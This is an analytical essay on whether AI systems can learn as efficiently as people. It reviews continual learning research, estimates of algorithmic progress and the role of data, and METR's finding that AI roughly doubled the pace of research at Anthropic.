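Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which included OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its input. The Next Web warned against reading the two results as progress over time, since the model was the same and only the software around it differed. The comparison therefore shows that, at least in short, self-contained games, better handling of notes and past observations can make up for much of what looks like poor learning. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is as generally intelligent as a person.

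### Where continual learning stands

A system that can learn quickly within one session still has to keep what it learned. Companies mostly rely on stored notes, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to the diary of a person who can't form new memories. The software around a model can save summaries, search a database for relevant documents, or load a file of instructions at the start of each coding session. Developers now also train models to manage their own notes. In a method called Context-Folding, the model splits off part of a task, completes it and keeps only a short summary, which lets it work with a tenth as much material in its input.

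Notes can hold a lot, since a 128,000-token input has room for a 300-page book and some models accept one or two million tokens. But the model has to find the right note and work out its significance afresh each time. An experienced mechanic can recognise a rattling noise without looking up her notes, because years of practice have changed what she hears. Notes may not give the same kind of skill to a model whose weights never change. The researcher and blogger Nathan Lambert is more optimistic. Transformer reported in early 2026 that he had told readers further scaling would produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

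The alternative is to update the weights themselves. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages earlier learning. It happens because a network stores what it has learned across all its weights. Researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests that it is worse in larger language models. The brain seems to avoid it by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which quickly stores new memories in patterns that hardly overlap, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

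Developers can limit the damage by mixing old training material with the new. They can also freeze the original network and train a small set of additional weights on top, a technique called LoRA. This works for small changes, such as a house style, but not for large new skills.

Titans, a design from Google Research, adds a small memory network to the main model and updates only the memory's weights, making larger changes when the input is surprising. Hope, from the same researchers, has layers that update at different speeds, so the fast layers can learn new material while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. In one test, models learned two rarely written languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model working from its input largely forgot the first language when it learned the second. A version with three of the new memory layers retained almost all of the first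 language.

These results are promising, but the experiments were small. The largest Titans experiment used 760 million parameters and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion, thousands of times fewer than Patel's guess for leading models. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". Google's tests measured whether Hope kept old knowledge, not whether it could learn new skills in real settings, and people still had to prepare the data. Liu thinks human-level learning would require a system to collect its own data from its experience and decide what problem to solve.

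Cost is another difficulty. If each user's copy learned separately, the company would have to store and run a different network for each user, instead of serving everyone cheaply with one. The first practical uses may therefore be models whose updates many people share, such as one that learns from the news, or a custom model for a large firm that can afford it.

Researchers at Anthropic expected faster progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was also hopeful and thought the field was three to five big papers away from solving it.

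With less than three months of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks doubtful but hasn't failed. In predictions published after the release of Mythos, Patel still places the "era of continual learning" in the future. If Douglas meant that models would learn from experience by updating their weights, while keeping their old skills, there is no public evidence of this at the scale of a leading model, though a company might have a working method that it hasn't announced. If he would accept good enough notes instead, he has a better case and could cite results like Astra's 99.9%. Amodei's remark was vaguer, so it is harder to score.

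### How to measure the gap

Estimates of how far machine learning lags behind human learning range from no gap to a factor of a million. Most of that range comes from researchers measuring different things, which two experiments would separate.

One experiment would measure how efficiently machines learn from scratch. Researchers would train a model on roughly what a child receives, perhaps 100 million words along with video from a camera on the child's head, and then compare it with 12-year-olds on understanding and reasoning instead of word prediction. If the model fell short, they would add data of the same kind until it caught up. The ratio of the two amounts of data would estimate the total gap. The test should include some blind or deaf people, so that the result doesn't depend on how we count sensory data. The researchers would also have to decide how to count rehearsal. Byrnes points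 out that a program might play 100 games against a real opponent and millions more in its own simulation. Counting only the 100 would make the program look far more efficient than it is, since people have limited time to replay games in their heads.

The other experiment matters more for an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers won't start from scratch. It would compare a trained model with a trained person on something new to both. Suppose a laboratory develops a new method for training networks and doesn't publish it. It gives an experienced engineer and an AI system the same description of the method, then shows them the records of completed training runs one at a time. Before seeing each result, both predict whether the run succeeded and suggest a fix if they think it failed. The laboratory counts how many records each needs before 80% of their predictions are right.

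The laboratory should run two versions of the AI system, one that keeps notes and one that updates its weights. A month later, after both versions and the engineer have learned a second method, it should test all three on the first method again. If the engineer needs 20 records and the AI system needs 40, a company can easily make up the difference by running more copies and working faster. If the system needs 20,000, the laboratory would have to do thousands of training runs just to teach its own researchers what it had invented.

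## How much of recent AI progress came from better learning methods

AI systems have become far more capable but still need vastly more data than people do. We can't infer much about learning methods from the past rate of software progress until we know what produced it. Besides better algorithms and cleaner data, companies may have gained from using old methods at a scale where they work better.

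### Measuring software progress

Researchers measure software progress by choosing a fixed score and working out how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. For example, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two of the Chinese company Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, needed about a tenth of the training compute, and performed better. Over a full year, the same rate would give a saving of

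10^(12/7.5) ≈ 40 times

The newer model is smaller but costs more to run, because it reasons at length before it answers. Users therefore pay for some of what was saved in training. But the two models were already very close in performance before the later stages of training, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain.

Comparing another pair of models gives a much lower figure. In a 2026 Epoch AI review of the evidence, Anson Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that came out five years later and took about the same compute to train. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Judging by how scores rose with compute in other GPT models, the improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by two to five each year.

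Studies of many models at once also disagree. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict text. It replaced the number of parameters and the amount of data in the Chinchilla law with "effective" quantities that grow by a fixed percentage each year, then looked for the growth rates that best fitted the results. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold fall each year. The study leaves out everything developers do after pre-training and stops before reasoning models appeared.

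Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability. In their main estimate, a model's capability is

C = k × log₁₀(F) + b

F is the training compute, k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. Suppose b rises by 8 points in a year. If k is 10, the improvement has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(8/10), or about 6. If k is 5, the multiplier is about 40. The result depends heavily on k, which the team estimated from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

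MIRI took a more direct approach. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold each year by the median of these lines, and 57-fold by a weighted average.

| Estimate | Score held fixed | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
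| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks combined | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Index of ten benchmarks | 16 to 57 times; overall guess 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's review | Capability, counting all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The range for the 2024 study comes from Epoch's later recalculation with newer data.

### Why the estimates differ

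MIRI measured catch-up, or how quickly later developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. Later developers can train on the first model's answers, a technique called distillation, and they know the goal is achievable. Researchers usually count only the compute that went into the later model, which makes it look very efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But the company with the best model has nothing better to copy, so MIRI's figure is probably too high for forecasting an intelligence explosion.

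Single models can also distort the results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and trained it to a similar level with about a fifth of the compute, probably just because xAI had used its compute less efficiently. Treating that difference as a month of progress would imply a yearly improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million times. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and one of Meta's models had inflated MIRI's results in this way. Without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that catch-up is much faster than threefold a year, but noted that newer models may also be better prepared for the tests.

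The statistical studies have a different weakness, which is that they treat every company as having equally good software at any given time. They underestimate progress if companies with better software also tend to use more compute, and overestimate it if those companies tend to use less. According to Epoch, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study found.

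*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates, all between threefold and fourfold a year: the 2024 study, a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and a study of falling prices. Their apparent agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2024 study measured the compute needed to train models and the price study measured the cost of running them. It seems fairly safe to say that software improves severalfold each year, but not to rely on any particular number.

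### How much depends on scale

Ho's own best guess of tenfold a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. This is odd, because the two models have fairly similar designs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind such totals. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time (an ablation experiment) and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same prediction loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a modern Transformer was 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading network design before the Transformer, but when they tested the changes together, the gain was only 7.9 times. Adding published estimates for improvements they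 hadn't tested, including better data, brought the total gain to about 76 times, compared with the roughly 22,000 times implied by the 2024 study.

The team then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(-q) for an LSTM and C^(-p) for a Transformer, where C is compute. The Transformer's saving in compute is then proportional to

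C^(1 − q/p)

If p and q are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If q is three quarters of p, the saving grows tenfold when compute increases 10,000-fold. In the experiments, the saving was about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one.

Extending these trends to the compute that leading models used in 2023, the team estimated three gains:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400 times

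The better balance between model size and data came from the Chinchilla law, which showed that developers had been making models too large for their data. When the three gains are measured in logarithms so that they can be added, the first two account for 88% of the total. Both grow with scale, while changes that help equally at every scale account for very little.

These figures assume that the trends continue for several orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which Epoch notes used up to about 10¹⁸ computer operations, and even fewer for LSTMs. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers but have rarely tried to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

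Growing compute made the Transformer more valuable, but the Transformer was also a better learning method in its own right. A company that had 2023's compute but only LSTMs could have gained a factor of 352 in efficiency by switching to Transformers. So a new design can still bring large gains when the stock of chips is fixed, but the advantage of an existing design stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

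Scale also makes new methods harder to find, because a design that excels in a huge model may look ordinary in a small test. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would have to find such designs without many full-scale trials.

### How much comes from better data

In his essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that people often credit algorithms with gains that came from data. His main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3's developers trained it on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Millidge thinks that matching Qwen3 with Llama 2's kind of data would take orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of that data were unlimited. He admits that he is relying on experience rather than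 detailed evidence, and suggests training old and new designs on old and new data to see whether design or data matters more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a published model design and training recipe, along with a public text collection, for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts to a heavily filtered scrape of the whole web. With 10¹⁹ operations of compute, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the separate factors would give 44, so the gains seem to overlap.

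This is the best direct evidence that data mattered more, but the models were tiny by current standards. Small models have little capacity to spare, so junk in their training data may do them more harm. Many design improvements matter mainly in large models or make it possible to train them. The tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and the experiment covered neither artificial data nor reinforcement learning. Patel and Han say that much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. Millidge counts it as the main true algorithmic advance of recent years, though it also depends on good practice material.

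One finding seems to support better learning instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 study for the claim that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that models get more out of each token. It suggests that, if so, data need not become a bottleneck. Of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, the study attributed 16.8% to more efficient use of data, only 2.1% to more efficient use of parameters, and the rest to larger models and more data.

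The study couldn't separate better learning from better data, so its result may not show rising sample efficiency. If a company deleted half of its training text, all of it spam, and its next model performed just as well, the formula would show a doubling in data efficiency even though the learning method hadn't changed. Ho now regards the result as consistent with the view that most gains came from better data, but he considers it weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters.

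### An experiment to separate the causes

A laboratory could repeat Patel and Han's experiment with much more compute, training all nine combinations of recipes and data from 2019, 2022 and 2025 at 10¹⁹, 10²¹ and 10²³ operations. If the advantage of newer data shrank from 12-fold to 3-fold as compute increased, while that of newer recipes grew from 4-fold to 40-fold, better methods would have mattered most for leading models. If the recipes' advantage stayed near 4-fold, data would be the better explanation. The tests should include skills that the people who chose the data weren't trying to improve.

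But all of these runs would measure savings in compute, and a method can save compute without needing fewer examples. To test how well each recipe learns from limited data, the laboratory could repeat the fixed-data test of Kim and colleagues, giving every recipe the same 200 million tokens and as much compute as it can use. If the 2025 recipe did no better than the 2019 one, the standard recipes would have become more compute-efficient but not more sample-efficient. The laboratory could test reinforcement learning in the same way, by giving old and new methods the same starting model and practice tasks.

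### Why open models trail by only a few months

Patel also treats how quickly competitors catch up as evidence that data is important. *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites an Epoch finding that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months. Competitors can collect a closed model's answers through its public service and train on them, but they can't copy its training settings or small design improvements this way. Patel argues that if these accounted for most progress, catching up would be harder.

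When competitors quickly copy a model's abilities, that is evidence that data is a good way to spread abilities, not that data created them. A model's answers can pass on its abilities however it acquired them. For example, a company might invent a learning method that lets a model master bookkeeping from 1,000 examples. A competitor with an older method could then train on a million of that model's answers and soon do the work almost as well, even though the original advance came entirely from the better learning method.

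Ideas can spread quickly too. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and the developers of open models often describe their methods. Once a company shows that something is possible, others know what to aim for. Epoch adds that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese companies have been catching up.

A four-month gap is also not large, even when software improves this fast. If software improves tenfold a year, a company four months behind needs 10^(4/12), or about 2.2 times as much compute to keep up. If it improves threefold, the company needs about 1.4 times as much. But the true gap may be longer than it looks, because companies can use new models internally before releasing them. A competitor that matched Mythos four months after its delayed release would have been about eight months behind. Developers may also have prepared open models more for the benchmarks than for ordinary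 work.

We could test Patel's explanation by looking at models that companies announce but don't immediately release. If competitors usually catch up only after they can use the new model, copying its answers is probably important. If they often match it before then, they must be getting the necessary ideas or data some other way. Even the first result wouldn't explain how the leading company got ahead.

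### What this means for the three views

The evidence fits the claim that current systems still learn inefficiently. Companies have made their models much better without clearly reducing the number of examples they need. This made Millidge slightly more cautious about timelines. He argues that if experts have to demonstrate so many skills one by one, the models still lack something central to learning. But the fact that the models improved anyway weakens the claim that progress has to wait for better learning.

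Whether data or scale produced the gains matters a great deal to people who think today's methods are enough to start the loop, because AI systems could take over much of the work on data. According to Patel and Han, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that many past improvements are easy to test, since a researcher can filter the text in two ways, train a small model on each version and keep the better one. Ho suggests that better practice environments might even be enough for a software intelligence explosion. But filtering can improve a fixed supply of human text only up to a point, and data that exceeds human quality is harder to make.

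If the gains depended on scale, the fixed stock of chips would be a more serious problem. Some of the progress that forecasters credit to research would have come from growing compute, so their estimates of r, the returns to research, would be too high. Ho notes that faster past progress raises the estimate of r. On balance, he now thinks an intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before his review, though he still sees perhaps a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year.

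Reed's view gains some support if data was the main cause of recent progress. Developers have collected or created data for the skills they can describe and test, so progress on benchmarks may be much faster than progress in jobs that leave few records. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 still beats Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. That loss hardly matters, but a similar gap in managing a hospital would matter, and the usual benchmarks would mostly miss it. Ho makes only a small allowance for this problem, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

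## Whether AI systems can discover better learning methods themselves

If better data and more compute produced most of the recent gains, AI systems could sustain progress for a while by preparing data and running experiments, without inventing new learning methods. They already seem to be helping a great deal inside one leading company, according to outside researchers with unusual access to its records. It is much less clear whether they can improve the learning methods themselves.

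### METR's study of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* draws on benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews.

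The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

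METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more compute every year before October 2025, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR didn't think these could explain why it has lasted.

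METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, 80% of the extra speed would disappear without AI, and progress would then run at

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2

times the old rate instead of 1.9 times.

The timing fits this explanation, because the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. The interviews fit it too. One researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions "because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Davidson expects automated researchers to carry out this kind of search, but here people still supply the ideas and Claude makes them easy to test.

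Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by making contributions of its own. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's findings in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to his summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

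METR also looked for anything that might block further progress over the next 12 months, and found no serious shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments. This counts somewhat against Reed's prediction that a lack of data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

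### How firm the doubling is

The result depends a good deal on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because METR added newer, unreleased models.

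The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A company that expands its runs in occasional leaps will seem to accelerate in any year with a leap, even if its compute grows no faster over the long run. Ord argues that, after allowing for this, progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast.

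| How the acceleration is estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Ord's reading, with Mythos as a one-off jump | 1.4 times |
| METR's analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The result might be lower with other companies' models included because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. METR also accepts that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. However, Rodriguez reports that nearly all of METR's alternative analyses gave a result of around two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison with public data, expecting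 to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by what he found.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Shlegeris's answer is reasonable, but accepting it means taking METR's judgement on trust, which METR itself says the public has to do more than is ideal. METR's team didn't fully agree, and much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations.

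There is also some reason to trust the outside team, METR, over Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold that is reached when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have passed a factor of two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

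Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes a filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had met the threshold. McCandlish promised in November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

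There is decent evidence of an acceleration, and somewhat weaker evidence that it amounts to a doubling. Neither is much evidence about learning methods. The index measures performance on clearly specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, and models can improve at those because their developers found better data, ran more experiments or fixed more bugs. METR saw historical figures on algorithmic efficiency and on how efficiently Anthropic's models learn from data. Those figures would be directly relevant to whether machines are learning better, but Anthropic allowed only a general description of the data it had shared.

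### Engineering without answers

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and asked the paper's own authors to grade what it produced. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't have read the answer during training. The graders had worked on the question themselves, so the result didn't depend on conference reviewers, who are overloaded and often inconsistent.

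The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results. Most of the work used Claude Opus 4.8, and a further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

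The agents therefore failed somewhere between running experiments and learning from them. Suppose an agent is asked why a training method stops working on long documents. It can write the code, train 50 small models and plot the results. But if there are three possible explanations, most of the 50 runs may be consistent with all of them. A good researcher would look for the one run that could rule out two of them, and would notice if its result was odd enough to suggest a fourth. Anthropic reports that Claude has the same weakness in choosing what to aim for.

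Two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues call their evidence early. Authors who have already found one answer may also judge a different one too harshly. The models are a few months old, and the strongest ones in METR's study finished training between July and October.

The two studies are more compatible than their headlines suggest, because METR measured what a large company achieved with its own researchers in charge, while Kirgis and colleagues measured what agents achieved alone. An agent that would pick the wrong research question on its own can still help a researcher get a great deal done if the researcher picks the right question and leaves the engineering to the agent.

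### What the companies count as automation

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own measures of how much of their research they have automated. Anthropic's index counts the work that Claude "leads" largely from beginning to end while people supervise. It stood at 26% in August 2026, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, so it could rise a long way without Claude discovering better learning methods. If a company divided a month's research into 100 equal tasks, Claude might lead 90 of them while people kept the ten that determine the purpose of the rest. The index would correctly be 90%, but the company would still depend on people for new ideas about learning.

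In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

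The definition leaves out almost everything that Kirgis's agents found difficult, because somebody has to define the task well before the intern begins. OpenAI's next goal does include it. The company hopes to have a system by March 2028 that can make further progress on deep learning, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Four ways to improve a model

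Suppose a company wants to make a model better at contract law and has 100,000 worked examples to train it on. An AI system could help in at least four ways.

An AI system could rewrite the training code so that the same run finishes in half the time. It could try 200 combinations of settings, such as how far each example moves the weights, and find one that gets the same result with 15% less compute. It could write a million more practice questions. Or it could invent a different rule for adjusting the weights, so that the model learns from 1,000 examples what used to take 100,000.

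AI systems could together double the pace of progress by coding, tuning and writing data, while the model kept learning about as inefficiently as before. Only a new learning rule would directly address the objection that machines learn badly.

Anthropic's clearest public evidence comes from a test it regularly gives each new model, which is to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. The figures are Anthropic's own, and nobody has audited them. Even if they are right, running the same training faster does not reduce the number of examples a model needs. The speedups are also limited, because a given set of chips can only do so many calculations a second.

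AI systems might find better learning methods by tuning existing ones. Much of the fivefold saving in data that Kim and colleagues estimated came from raising weight decay far above its usual value and averaging several models, neither of which required a new theory of learning. An AI system might have found the same thing by trying extreme values, and there may be other neglected settings. But matching people's data efficiency would take many gains of that size, and it isn't obvious that tuning can supply them.

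Researchers have also used machines to find new learning rules. In reinforcement learning, a rule turns the score of an attempt into changes in the network, and people normally design that rule. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adjusted the rule according to how well agents using it learned. The rule it found did better than the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games, and it also performed well in games not used in the search.

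This directly answers the objection that a poor learner couldn't find a better way to learn, since the program relied on trial and error and had no understanding of learning. It also gives some support to Davidson's claim that a learning method can carry over to unfamiliar tasks. But people had decided that the rule was worth searching for, what form it could take and how to score it, which was the part of the research that Kirgis's agents couldn't do. The games also gave immediate scores, and the agents still played an enormous amount, so the new rule brought machines little closer to learning a trade from a few weeks of experience.

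### "Lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who expects notes and further scaling to give models something like human continual learning, is less convinced by the idea of an explosion. He calls what AI companies are doing "lossy" self-improvement. In his view, AI systems do help to build their successors, but friction reduces the gain, so the process doesn't compound as Good's argument suggests.

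Code is an obvious place to look for such losses. Anthropic reports that its engineers now produce eight times as much code as they did before AI, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa worked out what an eightfold increase would mean for the researchers' overall output. Suppose that coding and everything else matter equally, and that researchers keep dividing their time between them as before. An eightfold increase in code then raises their output by

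8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa also considered two other cases. If code is nearly useless without more of the other work, researchers would have spent less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. Their overall output would still have risen only 2.75-fold. If code can largely replace the other work, researchers would have nearly doubled their coding time, and coding would need to be only 4.2 times as fast to produce the same eightfold increase. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth by counting lines of code.

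There are further losses between a researcher's output and a better model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, estimates their size by working backwards from METR's result:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of two to three times.
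2. Finding better methods takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter about equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in the pace of discovery, which gives 2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, she guesses, it may need to be about tenfold.

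Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about 12-fold in informal polls on the messaging service Slack. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but it adds little evidence. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and because people struggle to judge such gains accurately.

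If Cotra is roughly right that ten times the labour produces twice the progress, Lambert is correct that most of the benefit of the extra labour is lost. But METR measured the speedup that remained after these losses. Researchers at Anthropic were already waiting for chips, repeating each other's ideas and struggling to read all the results, and the company's pace still seems to have risen by between a third and a factor of three. The losses are therefore no reason to discount that increase. They might grow, though, and the feedback's ability to sustain itself depends on whether they do.

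Running more copies of a model probably helps least in the search for new learning methods. Suppose a company runs ten copies instead of one. It can give them ten different ordinary engineering jobs and get nearly ten times as much done. But if it asks all ten for a new learning method, they may well produce the same three suggestions, because they were trained on the same papers.

Cotra's tenfold increase in labour matches Davidson's guess for AI-human parity, when he expected overall progress to be about twice as fast. METR now estimates the same twofold speed-up. This doesn't mean that Anthropic has reached parity. If AI can't yet make the most important contributions by itself, Anthropic would presumably progress much more slowly without people than without AI. Perhaps AI assistance speeds up progress more than Davidson thought, or METR's estimate is too high. Other forecasters also expected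 a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong.

METR's finding is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that language models would help researchers about as much as search engines and programming libraries do. Doubling the pace would be a much larger effect. He could reply that Anthropic is progressing faster with an approach that won't reach superintelligence, and that building language models twice as quickly brings nobody closer to the method that replaces them. METR's benchmarks can't show whether he is right, since scores can rise quickly either way.

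### What would count as improving learning

A convincing test would hold the data fixed and let AI systems work on the method. Researchers could give the systems Kim and colleagues' best recipe for learning from 200 million tokens, along with a large compute budget, and ask them to get the same result from 20 million tokens. The systems would work for a few months without anyone suggesting ideas or choosing which ones to pursue.

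Researchers should compare the AI systems with a simple program that spends the same compute trying settings at random. If the program saved as much data as the AI systems did, the gain would be from tuning, which needs no research judgement. Researchers should also compare the AI systems with a team of people on the same budget, to see whether the systems had found anything unusual. The researchers should then test the winning method on much larger models and on something other than text.

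A model that succeeds may have revived a forgotten idea from one of the thousands of papers it has read, instead of inventing a new one. That would be useful to a company, and a large supply of neglected ideas might be enough to start the self-improvement loop, but we would learn less about what happens when the supply runs out. Kirgis's shadow evaluations would help distinguish revival from invention. Researchers who have found a new learning method could give agents the problem before publishing, then see whether the agents reach the same method or a better one.

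Public contests provide weaker evidence, but it is easier to get. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed score in the shortest time, and METR's *Notes* describe an attempt to separate people's contributions from agents'. The speedrun rewards fast code as much as good learning methods, so a contest with a fixed amount of text and unlimited training time would be a better guide, especially if agents began to win it with changes that nobody had given them as options.

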